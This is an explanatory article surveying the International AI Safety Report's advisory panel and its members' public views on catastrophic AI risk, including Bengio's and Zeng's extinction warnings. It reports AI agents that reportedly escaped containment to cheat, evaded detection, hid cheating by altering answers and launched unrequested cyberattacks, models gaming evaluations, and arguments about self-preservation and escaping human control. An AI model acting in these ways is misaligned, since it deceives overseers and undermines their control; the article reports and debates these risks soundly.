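# What members of the International AI Safety Report's advisory panel have said about catastrophic AI risk

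## How the panel was chosen and what it put on record

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring scientific review of what advanced AI can do, what harm it might cause and how to limit that harm. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. About 30 governments and three international bodies have each nominated one member of the Expert Advisory Panel, which advises him. Some are AI researchers, some run companies, and about half hold public office. Several panel members have spoken publicly about catastrophic AI risk, meaning harm on the scale of a whole society or larger, up to human extinction, and they disagree about it.

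The Report began at the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the countries present, along with the European Union and the United Nations, agreed to support a shared review of the science. The UK then commissioned Bengio to lead it, according to a UK government web notice about the panel, *International AI Safety Report* (2024). Three editions have followed: the interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio 2024), in May 2024; the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio 2025), in January 2025; and the second full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues 2026) in February 2026. All three cover general-purpose AI, which can perform a wide variety of tasks.

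The panel's rules date from February 2024. The UK government based them loosely on bodies such as the IPCC, which reviews climate science for the UN, but the Chair has far more power than that comparison suggests. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the procedures. Nations choose their own panel members, and membership is reviewed after each AI summit. The Chair picks the writers. Panel members meet at least twice per edition, with the Chair presiding, and comment on drafts; a secretariat collates the comments. The Chair and secretariat seek consensus among members, and the Chair decides if they can't reach it. The rules don't provide for a panel vote or sign-off. Members do see a near-final version, and anyone who still objects may have a "differing view" printed in a footnote or appendix.

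They also bar policy recommendations. The first two editions carry a disclaimer that the text does not represent the views of the Chair, of any individual writer or adviser, or of any supporting government. The 2026 edition weakened this to "does not necessarily represent". By then, however, the editors had added a stricter line about the panel. It first appeared in a short October 2025 update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), which specified that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and endorsed no policy or regulatory approach.

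Being listed as a panel member is therefore poor evidence of a person's views, which have to be found in their own statements. A member may have asked for a change and been refused, or may have objected without asking for the objection to be printed. A member who thinks loss of control is a fantasy is not bound by the pages that discuss it, and one who fears extinction cannot cite the Report as proof that the panel agrees. The UK government expects members to share and promote the findings in their own countries, which can look like endorsement, but a member can do so while thinking some of the findings are wrong.

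### Who has held the seats

The panel had 32 members in May 2024, from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had gained a seat by January 2025. The table combines the lists in the interim and January 2025 editions with a July 2025 list from the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. People with no date beside their names appear in all three lists. The name of Australia's current member comes from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), a page the department has since updated.

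| Seat | Holder or holders | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Bronwyn Fox (2024 to January 2025); vacant July 2025; Liming Zhu (2026 edition) | CSIRO, the national science agency, then University of New South Wales; Data61, CSIRO |
| Brazil | André Carlos Ponce de Leon Ferreira de Carvalho | Professor, University of São Paulo |
| Canada | Mona Nemer | Chief Science Advisor |
| Chile | Raquel Pezoa Rivera | Federico Santa María Technical University |
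| China | Yi Zeng | Professor, Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| EU | Juha Heikkilä | Adviser, European AI Office |
| France | Guillaume Avrin | National Coordinator for AI |
| Germany | Antonio Krüger | CEO, German Research Center for AI |
| India | Balaraman Ravindran | Professor, IIT Madras |
| Indonesia | Hammam Riza | President, KORIKA |
| Ireland | Ciarán Seoighe | Deputy director general, Research Ireland |
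| Israel | Ziv Katzir | Israel Innovation Authority |
| Italy | Andrea Monti | Legal expert to the undersecretary for digital transformation |
| Japan | Hiroaki Kitano | Chief technology officer, Sony Group |
| Kenya | Mary Kerema (2024, interim); Nusu Mwamanzi (January 2025); Kerema (July 2025) | ICT ministry |
| Mexico | José Ramón López Portillo | Managing director, LobsterTel |
| Netherlands | Haroon Sheikh | Scientific Council for Government Policy |
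| New Zealand | Gill Jolly | Chief science advisor, business ministry |
| Nigeria | Olubunmi Ajala | Adviser to the communications minister |
| OECD | Jerry Sheehan (January 2025); Audrey Plonk (July 2025) | Director; deputy director, science and technology directorate |
| Philippines | Dominic Ligot (2024 to January 2025); vacant July 2025 | CirroLytix |
| Rwanda | Crystal Rugege | Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution |
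| Saudi Arabia | Fahad Albalawi | Saudi Authority for Data and AI |
| Singapore | Denise Wong | Infocomm Media Development Authority |
| South Korea | Kyoung Mu Lee | Seoul National University |
| Spain | Nuria Oliver | Director, ELLIS Alicante |
| Switzerland | Christian Busch | Federal economics and research department |
| Türkiye | Ahmet Halit Hatip | Industry and technology ministry |
| Ukraine | Oleksii Molchanovskyi | Chair, expert committee on AI development |
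| UAE | Marwan Alserkal (2024 to January 2025); Noora AlMalek (July 2025) | Prime Minister's Office; national AI office |
| UK | Angela McLean (2024); Chris Johnson (from January 2025) | Government Chief Scientific Adviser; science department's chief scientific adviser |
| UN | Amandeep Gill | Envoy on technology |
| US | Saif M. Khan (2024 to January 2025); Abby Warren (July 2025); no seat in the 2026 edition | Department of Commerce |

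The table follows the Report for South Korea. The UK government's July 2025 list described Lee as technical adviser to the communications minister, which looks like a copying error because the list used exactly the same words for Nigeria's Ajala.

The loss of the American seat is the change that matters most, since the United States is home to most of the leading AI developers. The US had a nominee in July 2025. In November 2025 a second short update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), still described a panel drawn from 30 countries. Three months later the 2026 edition named 29, without the US, and a page on Bengio's own site, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), gives the same count. Readers of the press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of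 the International AI Safety Report, 2026), could easily miss this, because it refers to nominees from "more than 30 countries and international organisations", which is true only if the EU, the OECD and the UN are added to the 29.

Bengio confirmed at the launch that the US had declined to back the edition. He said it gave feedback on earlier versions but would not sign the final one. The reason is unclear, and the Department of Commerce, where both American nominees worked, did not respond when a reporter asked. The US may have disliked the text, or it may have been leaving international arrangements in general, as it had quit the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January. Panel members have no approval role, so the refusal removed political backing without changing how the Report is written.

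### The joint text on pace and loss of control

The contributors' collective statements mostly describe their disagreement. In the interim edition they wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major" about capabilities, risks and remedies, and they repeated this in January 2025. In the 2026 edition they put it more mildly, writing that they differ on some points but share a belief in open scientific discussion.

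The interim edition reported that some experts thought progress was by far most likely to slow, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. They disagreed about "scaling", which means training models with ever more computing power and data. If scaling and refinements of known methods are enough to fix problems such as unreliability, progress should be fast. If fixing them takes new research breakthroughs, nobody can say when those will come. In the interim edition, Bengio and his colleagues projected that, on current trends, developers would by the end of 2026 train some models with 40 to 100 times the computing power used for the largest model published in 2023. By January 2025 the projection was roughly 100 times by the end of 2026 and 10,000 times by 2030, though shortages of data, chips, capital and electricity could slow this growth.

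That edition was out of date before it appeared, because OpenAI published early test results for a model called o3 after the writers had stopped work on 5 December 2024. In a note at the front, Bengio wrote that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that he had until recently thought out of reach. He took the results as evidence that the pace of AI progress might stay high or even accelerate, and added that nobody outside OpenAI yet knew how the model performed on open-ended, real-world tasks.

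The 2026 edition gives as wide a range of possibilities for AI progress as before. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will stall, continue at its recent rate, or speed up dramatically because AI systems begin to accelerate AI research. They added four scenarios from the OECD, running from stagnation to acceleration, and forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute. They also wrote that most experts expect AI to keep improving, so the disagreement is now largely about speed.

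The report's definition of loss of control became tighter in January 2025. In May 2024 it meant that society could no longer meaningfully constrain AI systems, even once they were plainly causing harm. Since January 2025 it has meant that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The contributors reported broad consensus in 2024 and 2025 that existing systems lacked the capabilities to bring this about, and the 2026 edition, which rests on evidence published before December 2025, reached the same conclusion about current systems. The January 2025 edition described "modest" advances towards the relevant abilities, such as using computers autonomously and finding ways round human oversight. A year later, the contributors reported that models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in evaluations, so testers might miss a dangerous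 ability before release. This also weakens the conclusion that current systems are incapable of causing loss of control, because it depends partly on the same kind of test.

The January 2025 edition states the range of expert opinion most plainly. Some experts consider loss of control within the next several years implausible, some consider it likely, and others give it a modest probability but think it deserves attention because the harm could be so great. On the wider group of emerging dangers, which includes AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, some experts think the risk is decades away and others expect harm to whole societies within a few years. The passage doesn't count how many hold each view, and it describes experts in general, so it doesn't show where the panel stands. The interim edition attributes much of the disagreement to different expectations about how fast capabilities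 will grow, how societies will respond, and whether the response will work. Two members could therefore agree on every technical fact and still disagree about the danger because one has more trust in governments to respond well.

### Ireland's objections

Only one member, Ciarán Seoighe, used the right to print a differing view in the interim edition, and entered two. Seoighe was then at Science Foundation Ireland, the state research funder that preceded Research Ireland.

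Seoighe's first objection was that the tone was excessively negative. He granted that the text described the future of AI as open, but argued that its language could leave the impression that humanity's outlook was bleak no matter what steps anyone took. He thought this could weaken the Report's effect on policymakers. He did not dispute any estimate of risk.

His second entry asked for three additions to later editions. He wanted a technical and socio-technical assessment of how generative AI affects the information ecosystem, education and democratic processes. He also wanted the Report to cover the range of regulatory approaches that could reduce risks to society, alongside technical fixes. Finally, he asked it to cover human rights assessments, carried out before anyone develops or deploys a system, as a way of reducing risk. He called leaving these assessments out a significant omission.

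In his interviews, Seoighe favours regulation but offers no timeline of his own. Before the interim edition came out, he told the Business Post in *UK-led AI risk report will avoid 'late scramble' on safety* that the Report was crucial to avoiding a late "scramble" to regulate, and he promised policymakers broad guidance on future rules. The procedures don't allow that much, and by the following January he was describing the job more narrowly. He told Silicon Republic in *'The stakes are high'* (2025) that the Report sets out what can go wrong and leaves the rules to policymakers.

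Seoighe said much of the disagreement among experts was about timing. Some expected loss of control sooner rather than later, and others thought it was decades away. The risks exist, he said, but "we just don't know to what extent or how quickly" they might arrive. He doubted that current growth could simply be extrapolated, because he said a couple more years of exponential growth at the current rate would require more power than the whole planet can generate. His arithmetic is loose, and the edition published that same week cited research suggesting that rapid scaling could remain physically feasible for at least several years. Seoighe still expected further disruptive advances and did not treat the energy limit as a reason to dismiss the danger.

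Seoighe drew on the views of Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist and senior adviser to the Report, when discussing regulation. Russell says the task is to make AI that is safe by design, rather than to build AI first and try to control it afterwards. Seoighe also used Russell's comparison with aviation: AI is at the stage of the Wright brothers, before jets, so there is still time to set rules, provided they do not stifle innovation.

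He told Silicon Republic that Ireland had flagged the gap on human rights in earlier drafts and that he was satisfied with how the team in the UK addressed it in later versions. He also described himself as a conduit for Irish AI experts, naming Barry O'Sullivan, Alan Smeaton and Susan Leavy, an AI ethicist, so his printed objections may reflect the opinions of several people. He placed Leavy in the core writing group, but the January 2025 edition lists her among the senior advisers.

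The complaint about tone also seems to have influenced the report, though no source makes the connection. The January 2025 edition has a new passage, close to Seoighe's point, which warns that uncertainty "can evoke fatalism" and make AI look like something that happens to people, when their own choices will determine its course.

Neither the January 2025 nor the 2026 edition lists a section of differing views in its contents. The rules also allow objections in footnotes and do not require objections to be printed at all, so the lack of a section does not prove that every member was satisfied.

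The 2026 edition then reduced its coverage of the topics on which Seoighe had won his point. After what Bengio called extensive consultation, the writers narrowed the Report to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped bias, privacy, environmental impacts and copyright. The AI divide between countries and market concentration also lost their separate sections. The writers kept manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control and jobs, and added a section on risks to human autonomy. Bengio and colleagues reasoned that careful analysis is most valuable where the science is least developed, and that other bodies, including a new UN scientific panel, could assess the broader effects, among which they listed human rights.

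## Yoshua Bengio and Yi Zeng: warnings of human extinction

Yoshua Bengio, the Report's Chair, and Yi Zeng, China's nominee to its advisory panel, have both warned in their own names that AI could cause human extinction. Zeng works on brain-inspired AI and heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The two have signed several of the same appeals, and both distrust the way companies now train AI to behave. But Bengio wants to build AI with no goals of its own, while Zeng hopes for AI that cares about people for its own reasons.

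### What they signed

Both men signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No leading laboratory paused. Nuria Oliver, Spain's nominee to the panel, criticised the letter.

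Two months later both signed the Statement on AI Risk, a one-sentence declaration that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, which organised it, lists Zeng among the AI scientists, and TechNode, which covers Chinese technology, counted him as one of three Chinese experts among more than 370 early signatories. The statement doesn't specify a probability, a date or a remedy. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also signed it, and their companies continued to develop AI.

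Bengio signed the much stronger demand of 22 October 2025, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. In a comment in Hardin's press release for the launch, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, he wrote that frontier systems could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks "within just a few years". He also wrote of what it would take to "safely advance toward superintelligence", so he was not asking for a permanent ban.

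It is unclear whether Zeng signed the prohibition letter, and there is some reason to doubt it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, collected his public positions in a memo, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The memo lists both of his 2023 signatures and no later one. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) describes the letter when introducing an interview with Zeng, but does not call him a signatory. Almost 65,000 people had signed within weeks, according to the Future of Life Institute, so his absence from short lists of signatories proves little.

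Bengio and Zeng both signed a call issued in March 2026 by The Elders, a group of former heads of state and other public figures. *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026) urges governments to regulate AI companies and lists concerns about military use, surveillance, disinformation and the electricity and water that data centres consume. It does not mention extinction, and both men evidently think AI's other risks need attention too.

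### The Chair and the campaigner

As Chair, Bengio is not allowed to make policy recommendations. His January 2025 note on OpenAI's o3 discussed the pace of progress and made none. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl likewise presented the 2026 edition as a synthesis of evidence whose independent writers had full discretion over the content.

Seven months after that edition appeared, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (2026), he called the dangers of uncontrolled AI "real and imminent", accused a handful of companies and countries of taking reckless risks with humanity's fate, and asked for binding rules. The Report had concluded in February that current systems lacked the capabilities to bring about loss of control. The two differ partly because the Report rests on evidence from before December 2025, while the speech responded to events of the following summer. He also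 gave the speech in his own name, not as the Report's Chair, so it is not a finding of the Report, and the Report's caution is a poor guide to his personal fears.

### How Bengio gets from training to catastrophe

Bengio's argument in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) starts with how developers train these models. They first train a model to imitate an enormous body of human writing. People with goals wrote that text, so the model picks up goals along with the patterns in it. Developers then use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. They reward correct answers, completed tasks, and behaviour that human raters approve of. The finished system acts as if it were pursuing whatever earned the reward. But pleasing raters is a vague goal, and a model can achieve it by flattering or deceiving them.

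Some goals help a system achieve almost any other goal. A system can't finish its task if someone switches it off, so staying in operation is useful, as are learning about the world and gaining control over it. Researchers call these instrumental goals, and nobody has to program them in. Larger models trained for longer are better at finding actions that achieve their goals, so Bengio expects misbehaviour to become more severe as capabilities grow, unless developers change the principles by which they train the most advanced models. He offers all this as a set of hypotheses, and says that words such as "seek" and "try" are shorthand and that the argument does not require AI to be conscious.

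At a meeting at UN headquarters in September 2026, Bengio said that three conditions must coincide before the danger is serious: the system has a misaligned goal, meaning one that people did not intend; it is capable enough to pursue that goal; and its environment allows it to act. The Manila Times covered the meeting in *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026). Cybersecurity and human monitoring mostly restrict the environment, and Bengio thinks they cannot be enough by themselves because a capable AI could break through a technical barrier or persuade someone to open it. If capabilities keep growing and nobody solves the problem of misaligned goals, he said, it is "almost certain" that some AIs will be clever enough to get past any defences people put up.

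In an AFP interview published by The Korea Times as *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said that in the longer term AI might not need human beings to do things in the physical world. In that case, he said, "one extreme could be the destruction of humanity". He acknowledged that this was an extreme, and said that even an AI that shut down a banking system would be very serious. He also told the World Economic Forum that nobody would be able to unplug a system that could copy itself across many computers.

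This last step is the weakest part of Bengio's argument. He explains fairly well why an AI might escape control and why it might stop depending on people, but he says much less about why its goals would then require everyone's death rather than some other bad outcome.

### The agent incidents of 2026

Events in the summer of 2026 gave a lot of support to the earlier part of the argument. In July a swarm of AI agents, programs that can take actions on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed the breach. According to Bengio, agents in that summer's incidents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection, launched coordinated cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, and changed their answers to hide the cheating. He told the Security Council that these acts would be crimes if a human had committed them.

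Some people suspected a marketing stunt, and President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes" in the week of the AFP interview. Bengio replied that many independent experts had validated the behaviour, and his essay links to an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The incidents show all three of his conditions occurring together outside a thought experiment. But the agents were cheating on assigned work, and the incidents don't show an AI trying to hold on to power. Bengio would presumably reply that the same kind of training could produce both behaviours, and that the next agents will be more capable.

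### How likely, and how soon

In October 2025, Bengio said that even a 1% chance of extinction, or of a lesser catastrophe such as the destruction of democracy, would be unacceptable, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*. This figure, the only percentage in his recent statements, describes the risk he would refuse to tolerate, not his estimate of the risk. In the same interview, he said that major risks could appear in five to ten years and that people should prepare for them to come sooner.

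Bengio's fears were already severe in 2024, but he sounded surer of them later. In the *Podcast with Yoshua Bengio on why AI labs are playing dice* (2024), he said that building machines that are superior to people and follow their own wants is "playing dice with humanity's future", and that governments should criminalise it as they do human cloning. That October, Lowey (2024), in *AI development is like speeding in a car*, reported his comparison of AI development to driving a mountain road in fog. Bengio said there might be a precipice ahead, but "we just don't have enough scientific evidence" to know. He repeated the comparison at the Security Council in September 2026, this time with his children and grandson in the car, but still granted that the future was "uncertain and debated". By November, CBS News was quoting him in the title of *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer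 Yoshua Bengio says* (2026).

He seems to use "imminent" to mean that loss of control is beginning now and could end in extinction. In the AFP interview, a week or so before the speech, he described AI that can manage without people as a longer-term prospect. The near-term dangers he described were break-ins at companies and the manipulation of individuals, which could have sweeping consequences for democracies.

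In his October 2026 essay for the news site Transformer, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he admits that for years he played down the arguments of colleagues who thought the field was building something unsafe, because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. ChatGPT led him to stop. The essay is also more hopeful than his speeches. He has "never been more confident" that AI can remain under human control, but says he lacks time.

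### Licences, treaties and an AI without an ego

Bengio asked the Security Council for an agreement that no company or country will develop a system that could cause large-scale harm. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train, and then that it is safe to deploy. Governments would license frontier AI as they license medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants, and would require liability insurance. Companies would report every security incident, using a shared definition. He told AFP that treaties have to support all this because the problem, like nuclear weapons, is international.

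Bengio himself points out a problem with the nuclear comparison. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic weapons under international control, but within a year the plan had failed because neither it nor the Soviet Union would leave the arms race first. The main nuclear treaties came only in the 1960s, and Bengio does not think the world can wait two decades for AI regulation. He doubts that governments will regulate in time, so he addressed the October essay to the staff of the leading AI companies. He asks those who put safety first to leave, though he grants that insiders have information and resources that outsiders do not.

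To pursue a technical remedy, Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit, in June 2025 with $30 million. In September 2026 Canada and Germany gave it a further CAN$300 million, about US$216 million. It is developing what Bengio calls "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but does not act. When asked whether another AI's planned action would cause harm, the system should give an honest probability and have no stake in the answer. Bengio describes this as AI without an "ego". Of his three conditions, LawZero is trying to remove the misaligned goal by building a system with no goals of its own, which would then check the agents that companies build.

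### Zeng's two routes to extinction

Zeng also warned the Security Council, three years before Bengio did, saying at its July 2023 meeting that the risk of AI "replacing and causing the extinction of humankind" exists in both the short term and the long term. He had explained the difference between the short-term and long-term risks a month earlier in an essay for the Global Times. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which he directs, also published the essay.

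Zeng's long-term worry is that superintelligent machines may regard people as people regard ants, and may compete with them for resources. He thinks researchers might be able to deal with this if they start now. He considers the short-term risk, which comes from AI being too stupid, more pressing. He argued that present systems process information without understanding it. An AI that has no idea what a human or death is could threaten human survival without registering it, and people might not notice in time. AI could also inflame hostility and prejudice between people, or kill them directly as an autonomous weapon. None of these short-term risks requires human-level intelligence.

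The incidents of 2026 only partly fit this picture, because agents that altered their answers to hide their cheating were not simply blundering. One of Zeng's later examples is closer to what happened. In a November 2025 lecture, which Yenching Academy summarised in *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All*, he imagined an AI told to finish a calculation no matter what, which then eliminates people to monopolise computing power. He added that he knew of a true case in which a military AI tried to attack the officer who was stopping it, but he gave no name, date or place. An American air force colonel told much the same story in 2023 and then said it had been a thought experiment, so Zeng's claim should not count as evidence without more detail.

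In late April 2026 Zeng spoke at an event Senator Bernie Sanders had organised on Capitol Hill, alongside Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, Max Tegmark of MIT and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. Zeng said that nobody has scientific evidence or "a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough" to avoid catastrophic risk. All four speakers agreed that uncontrollable AI is a plausible outcome and that current assessments may understate the risk, according to *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. In July Zeng repeated his extinction warning at the World Peace Forum in Beijing, in almost the same words he had used in 2023.

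These are Zeng's own views, not Chinese policy. But two Communist Party newspapers, the Global Times and the People's Daily, have published them, so he is not speaking as a dissident.

### A conscience or no goals at all

Today developers teach a model human values largely by having people rate its answers and rewarding the ones they prefer. In the interview that China Daily excerpted, Zeng told Peng Fei, a commentator at the People's Daily, that this would probably not work on a superintelligence. He expects such a system to be something like a living being, with its own consciousness and thoughts that people often cannot follow. Values from outside would then be just rules it had been given. His remark about incomprehensible thoughts also implies, though he did not say so, that people could not properly judge the answers they were rating. Even a small mismatch with human values could become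 a catastrophe if amplified by great capability. His ideal is therefore an AI that develops moral intuition, empathy and altruism by itself, and moves from complying with ethics to having morality.

Bengio has the same complaint about human feedback, but his reason is that raters can be fooled. He would see Zeng's remedy as a version of the danger, however. In the October 2025 interview, he said that an AI that is smarter than people and has its own preservation goals is like "a competitor to humanity". A machine with its own morality must have its own aims, and nobody can confirm that its empathy is real and not a performance that earned approval in training.

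Zeng's example of ants creates a worse problem for his argument. In the Yenching lecture he asked whether people who fear superintelligence have ever thought of protecting ants, and said that when he asks AI models about ants, they mostly list ways to use them as medicine, jam or animal feed. He meant this as a criticism of human self-centredness, but it also shows that a species can have empathy, altruism and moral intuition and still give almost no thought to much weaker creatures. Zeng would therefore need AI to be considerably more moral than its makers, and he has not explained how anyone would achieve this.

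Zeng makes the best objection to Bengio's plan. He said at the Beijing forum that no one can ever build a mathematically safe AI, whatever the method, as the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026). He concluded that people should never let AI make their decisions. Bengio could answer that an imperfect guard is still worth having. That would be a sufficient answer for most technologies, but it is harder for Bengio to defend because he will not accept a 1% chance of catastrophe. By his own account of training, a Scientist AI that learns from human writing will also encounter the same human goals in the text, and LawZero has to keep those goals out of the system. A safe system in Montreal also does not stop anyone else from building a dangerous one, so Bengio's technical plan depends on the treaties and licences that he doubts will arrive in time.

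Zeng's objection that no AI can be completely safe also applies to the AI with a conscience that he hopes for. He may intend strict human control for today's tools and morality for a superintelligence that people might be unable to control, but he has not said how people would get from one to the other. He told the Security Council in 2023 that it could take decades to give a superintelligence practical reasons to protect humankind. Bengio's five to ten years would be too short for that unless development slows, which Zeng wants. He told Peng that it is better to slow down a bit and lay a solid foundation for safety.

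## What researchers on the panel have said in essays, interviews and books

Bengio and Zeng want governments to treat extinction as a real possibility. Nuria Oliver, Spain's nominee and the scientific director of the research institute ELLIS Alicante, has argued most clearly against basing AI policy on it. Her article *A questionable pause in Artificial Intelligence* (Oliver, 2023) responded to the pause letter that Bengio and Zeng had signed. El País published it on 3 May 2023, before the panel existed.

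### Nuria Oliver's case against the pause

Oliver made the practical objection that OpenAI had disclosed too little about GPT-4 for outsiders to know what would count as "more powerful", the letter's threshold. She also thought six months was far too short to work out governance, since the EU had already spent over two years on its AI Act.

The first objection is good, because nobody can enforce a limit they can't measure. The second is weaker, because the signatories asked for *at least* six months and wanted the laboratories to spend the time on shared safety rules while governments sped up their own work. If sound regulation takes years and new models arrive every few months, that is also an argument for slowing down model development.

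Oliver objected mainly to the ideas behind the letter, which she traced to longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a leading moral priority, and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. She said longtermists think of progress as trillions of digital post-humans living in a vast simulation, and as the colonisation of space with the help of a friendly, all-powerful AI. She argued that someone who believes this can justify spending nothing on poverty or inequality today as long as neither threatens that future.

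This is the most extreme form of longtermism, and the fear of extinction doesn't depend on it. An AI that killed everyone would kill the roughly eight billion people alive now, which is terrible on almost any moral view. Bengio talks about his children and grandson. Whether an AI system could escape control also doesn't depend on the motives of the letter's organisers. Motives matter more to the question of who sets priorities, and Oliver was worried about this because she thought longtermist ideas had spread from the technology sector into government institutions.

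She then listed what she thought the letter had left out. Companies collect huge amounts of data without clear consent and may infringe the rights of the people who created it. They depend on badly paid workers, many in developing countries, to label data and correct AI systems. The systems can discriminate, invent facts, make mistakes that are easy to provoke, and influence people without their noticing. Large models have a large carbon footprint. A few companies and their billionaire owners hold most of the power. The signatories had mentioned propaganda and job losses, but most of her list was missing from the letter.

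She still called governance "a priority and a necessity", and she wanted governments to stop abusive practices by AI companies. She wrote that the AI race came from commercial decisions and from institutions that reacted too slowly, rather than from a collective choice by societies, so people could decide differently. In an interview with the Chilean newspaper La Tercera (*Nuria Oliver*, year uncertain), she again attacked "false technological determinism" and said that very few people feel able to use technology to solve their own problems or change society.

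Oliver was closer to the signatories on that point than her tone suggests, because they also objected to a race that nobody had voted for. She differed from them in wanting to change the race's purpose rather than interrupt it.

An interview from 29 February 2024, around the time the panel was starting work, explains some of her reluctance to stop. In the interview, Barcelona City Council's *Nuria Oliver* (2024), she said the world needs AI to deal with most of its great challenges, including climate change, the energy crisis and pandemics. She had led a working group that used data science against COVID-19 for more than two years. Her view implies that a long pause would slow work on these problems, though she didn't present it as an argument against one.

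In the same interview she set out the tests she thinks any AI system should meet, under the acronym FATEN. F is for fairness. A covers human autonomy, clear responsibility for what a system does, and the use of AI to augment human intelligence rather than replace it. T is for trust and transparency, and E is for education and for doing good. N is for non-maleficence, or avoiding harm, which for Oliver includes prudence, security, reliability and privacy. A system that escaped human control would fail several of these tests. She didn't mention extinction, though, and her example of lost autonomy was computational models of people's desires and personalities, which already exist and can steer people's decisions without their noticing. She said she had built such models herself.

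### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Oliver's argument that extinction "diverts attention" holds only if attention to one kind of harm reduces attention to the other. The best reply is that governments can deal with both, often using the same rules. If a government makes developers disclose what their models can do and lets outsiders test them, it will learn about discrimination as well as dangerous capabilities. People who fear extinction share Oliver's complaint about the secrecy surrounding GPT-4. Bengio and Zeng signed The Elders' appeal in 2026, which was entirely about nearer harms.

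The two agendas overlap only partly, because better tests for loss of control don't raise data workers' wages or settle who owns a photograph used in training. Oliver is right that the agendas compete on these problems, at least for money and legislators' time.

People may also pay too little attention to a danger that has never happened. In *Künstliche Intelligenz außer Kontrolle?*, Heil interviewed the writer Karl von Wendt, who pointed out that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had signed an appeal about AI risk shortly before the Bletchley Park summit. Kahneman wasn't an AI expert, but he knew a great deal about the mental weaknesses that make new, large-scale risks hard to judge. This is a reason to distrust the feeling that extinction is too strange to worry about, though it isn't evidence that the risk is large.

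The Report's history gives Oliver some support. The topics the writers cut from the 2026 edition, such as bias and privacy, were on her 2023 list. Leaving them to other bodies is reasonable if those bodies cover them. But the Report moved towards her concerns about autonomy by adding a section on it, which includes evidence that doctors who had used AI assistance became less attentive and worse at detecting tumours. It is unclear whether Oliver asked for either change.

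The politics of a pause have also changed a great deal since she wrote. By September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive was calling for slower development of powerful models and better control across the industry, and the heads of other AI companies agreed. In response, Hagendorff, Hennig and colleagues (2026) supported regulation and evaluation in *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?* and described the risks as real but hard to measure.

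A slowdown is now harder to dismiss as the project of a philosophical movement. Oliver could still object that the companies whose ambitions she blamed for the race should not set the terms for slowing it. But no 2025 or 2026 statement by her on extinction was found, so the El País article shows her view in 2023, which may have changed.

### Antonio Krüger and the missing airbag

Antonio Krüger, Germany's nominee, is chief executive of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). He worries about AI that fails people gradually, and he has become more insistent that the state should act.

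He has said little about extinction itself. In June 2023, Saarland Informatics Campus' *Warum KI nicht die Menschheit auslöscht und wieso Open Source hilft* (2023) announced a computer magazine's interview with him. The interview's headline was about why AI will not wipe out humanity and how open source helps, but an editor may have written it, and he had not yet joined the panel. In 2025, when he was a member, the broadcaster BR24 asked him whether AI was killing our future. He said no, according to Saarland University (2025), and pointed to the economic value it could create in Europe. His answer was about prosperity, so it would be a stretch to treat it as a considered view on human survival.

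Krüger was more specific in January 2025, when the first full edition of the report came out. In the English version of DFKI's announcement, *AI Safety Report erscheint als Auftakt zum AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said he saw "the greatest danger in faulty AI systems". He said systems that don't work in people's interests could become an important part of everyday life and have a "creeping influence on society".

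Krüger's emphasis on faulty systems doesn't necessarily mean he is relaxed about catastrophe. Suppose that banks, schools and public offices all come to rely on models that give distorted answers. Each error might be small, and there would be no obvious moment when someone would switch anything off. Krüger didn't spell out how bad this could get, but it could harm a whole society without a single disaster or a power-seeking machine.

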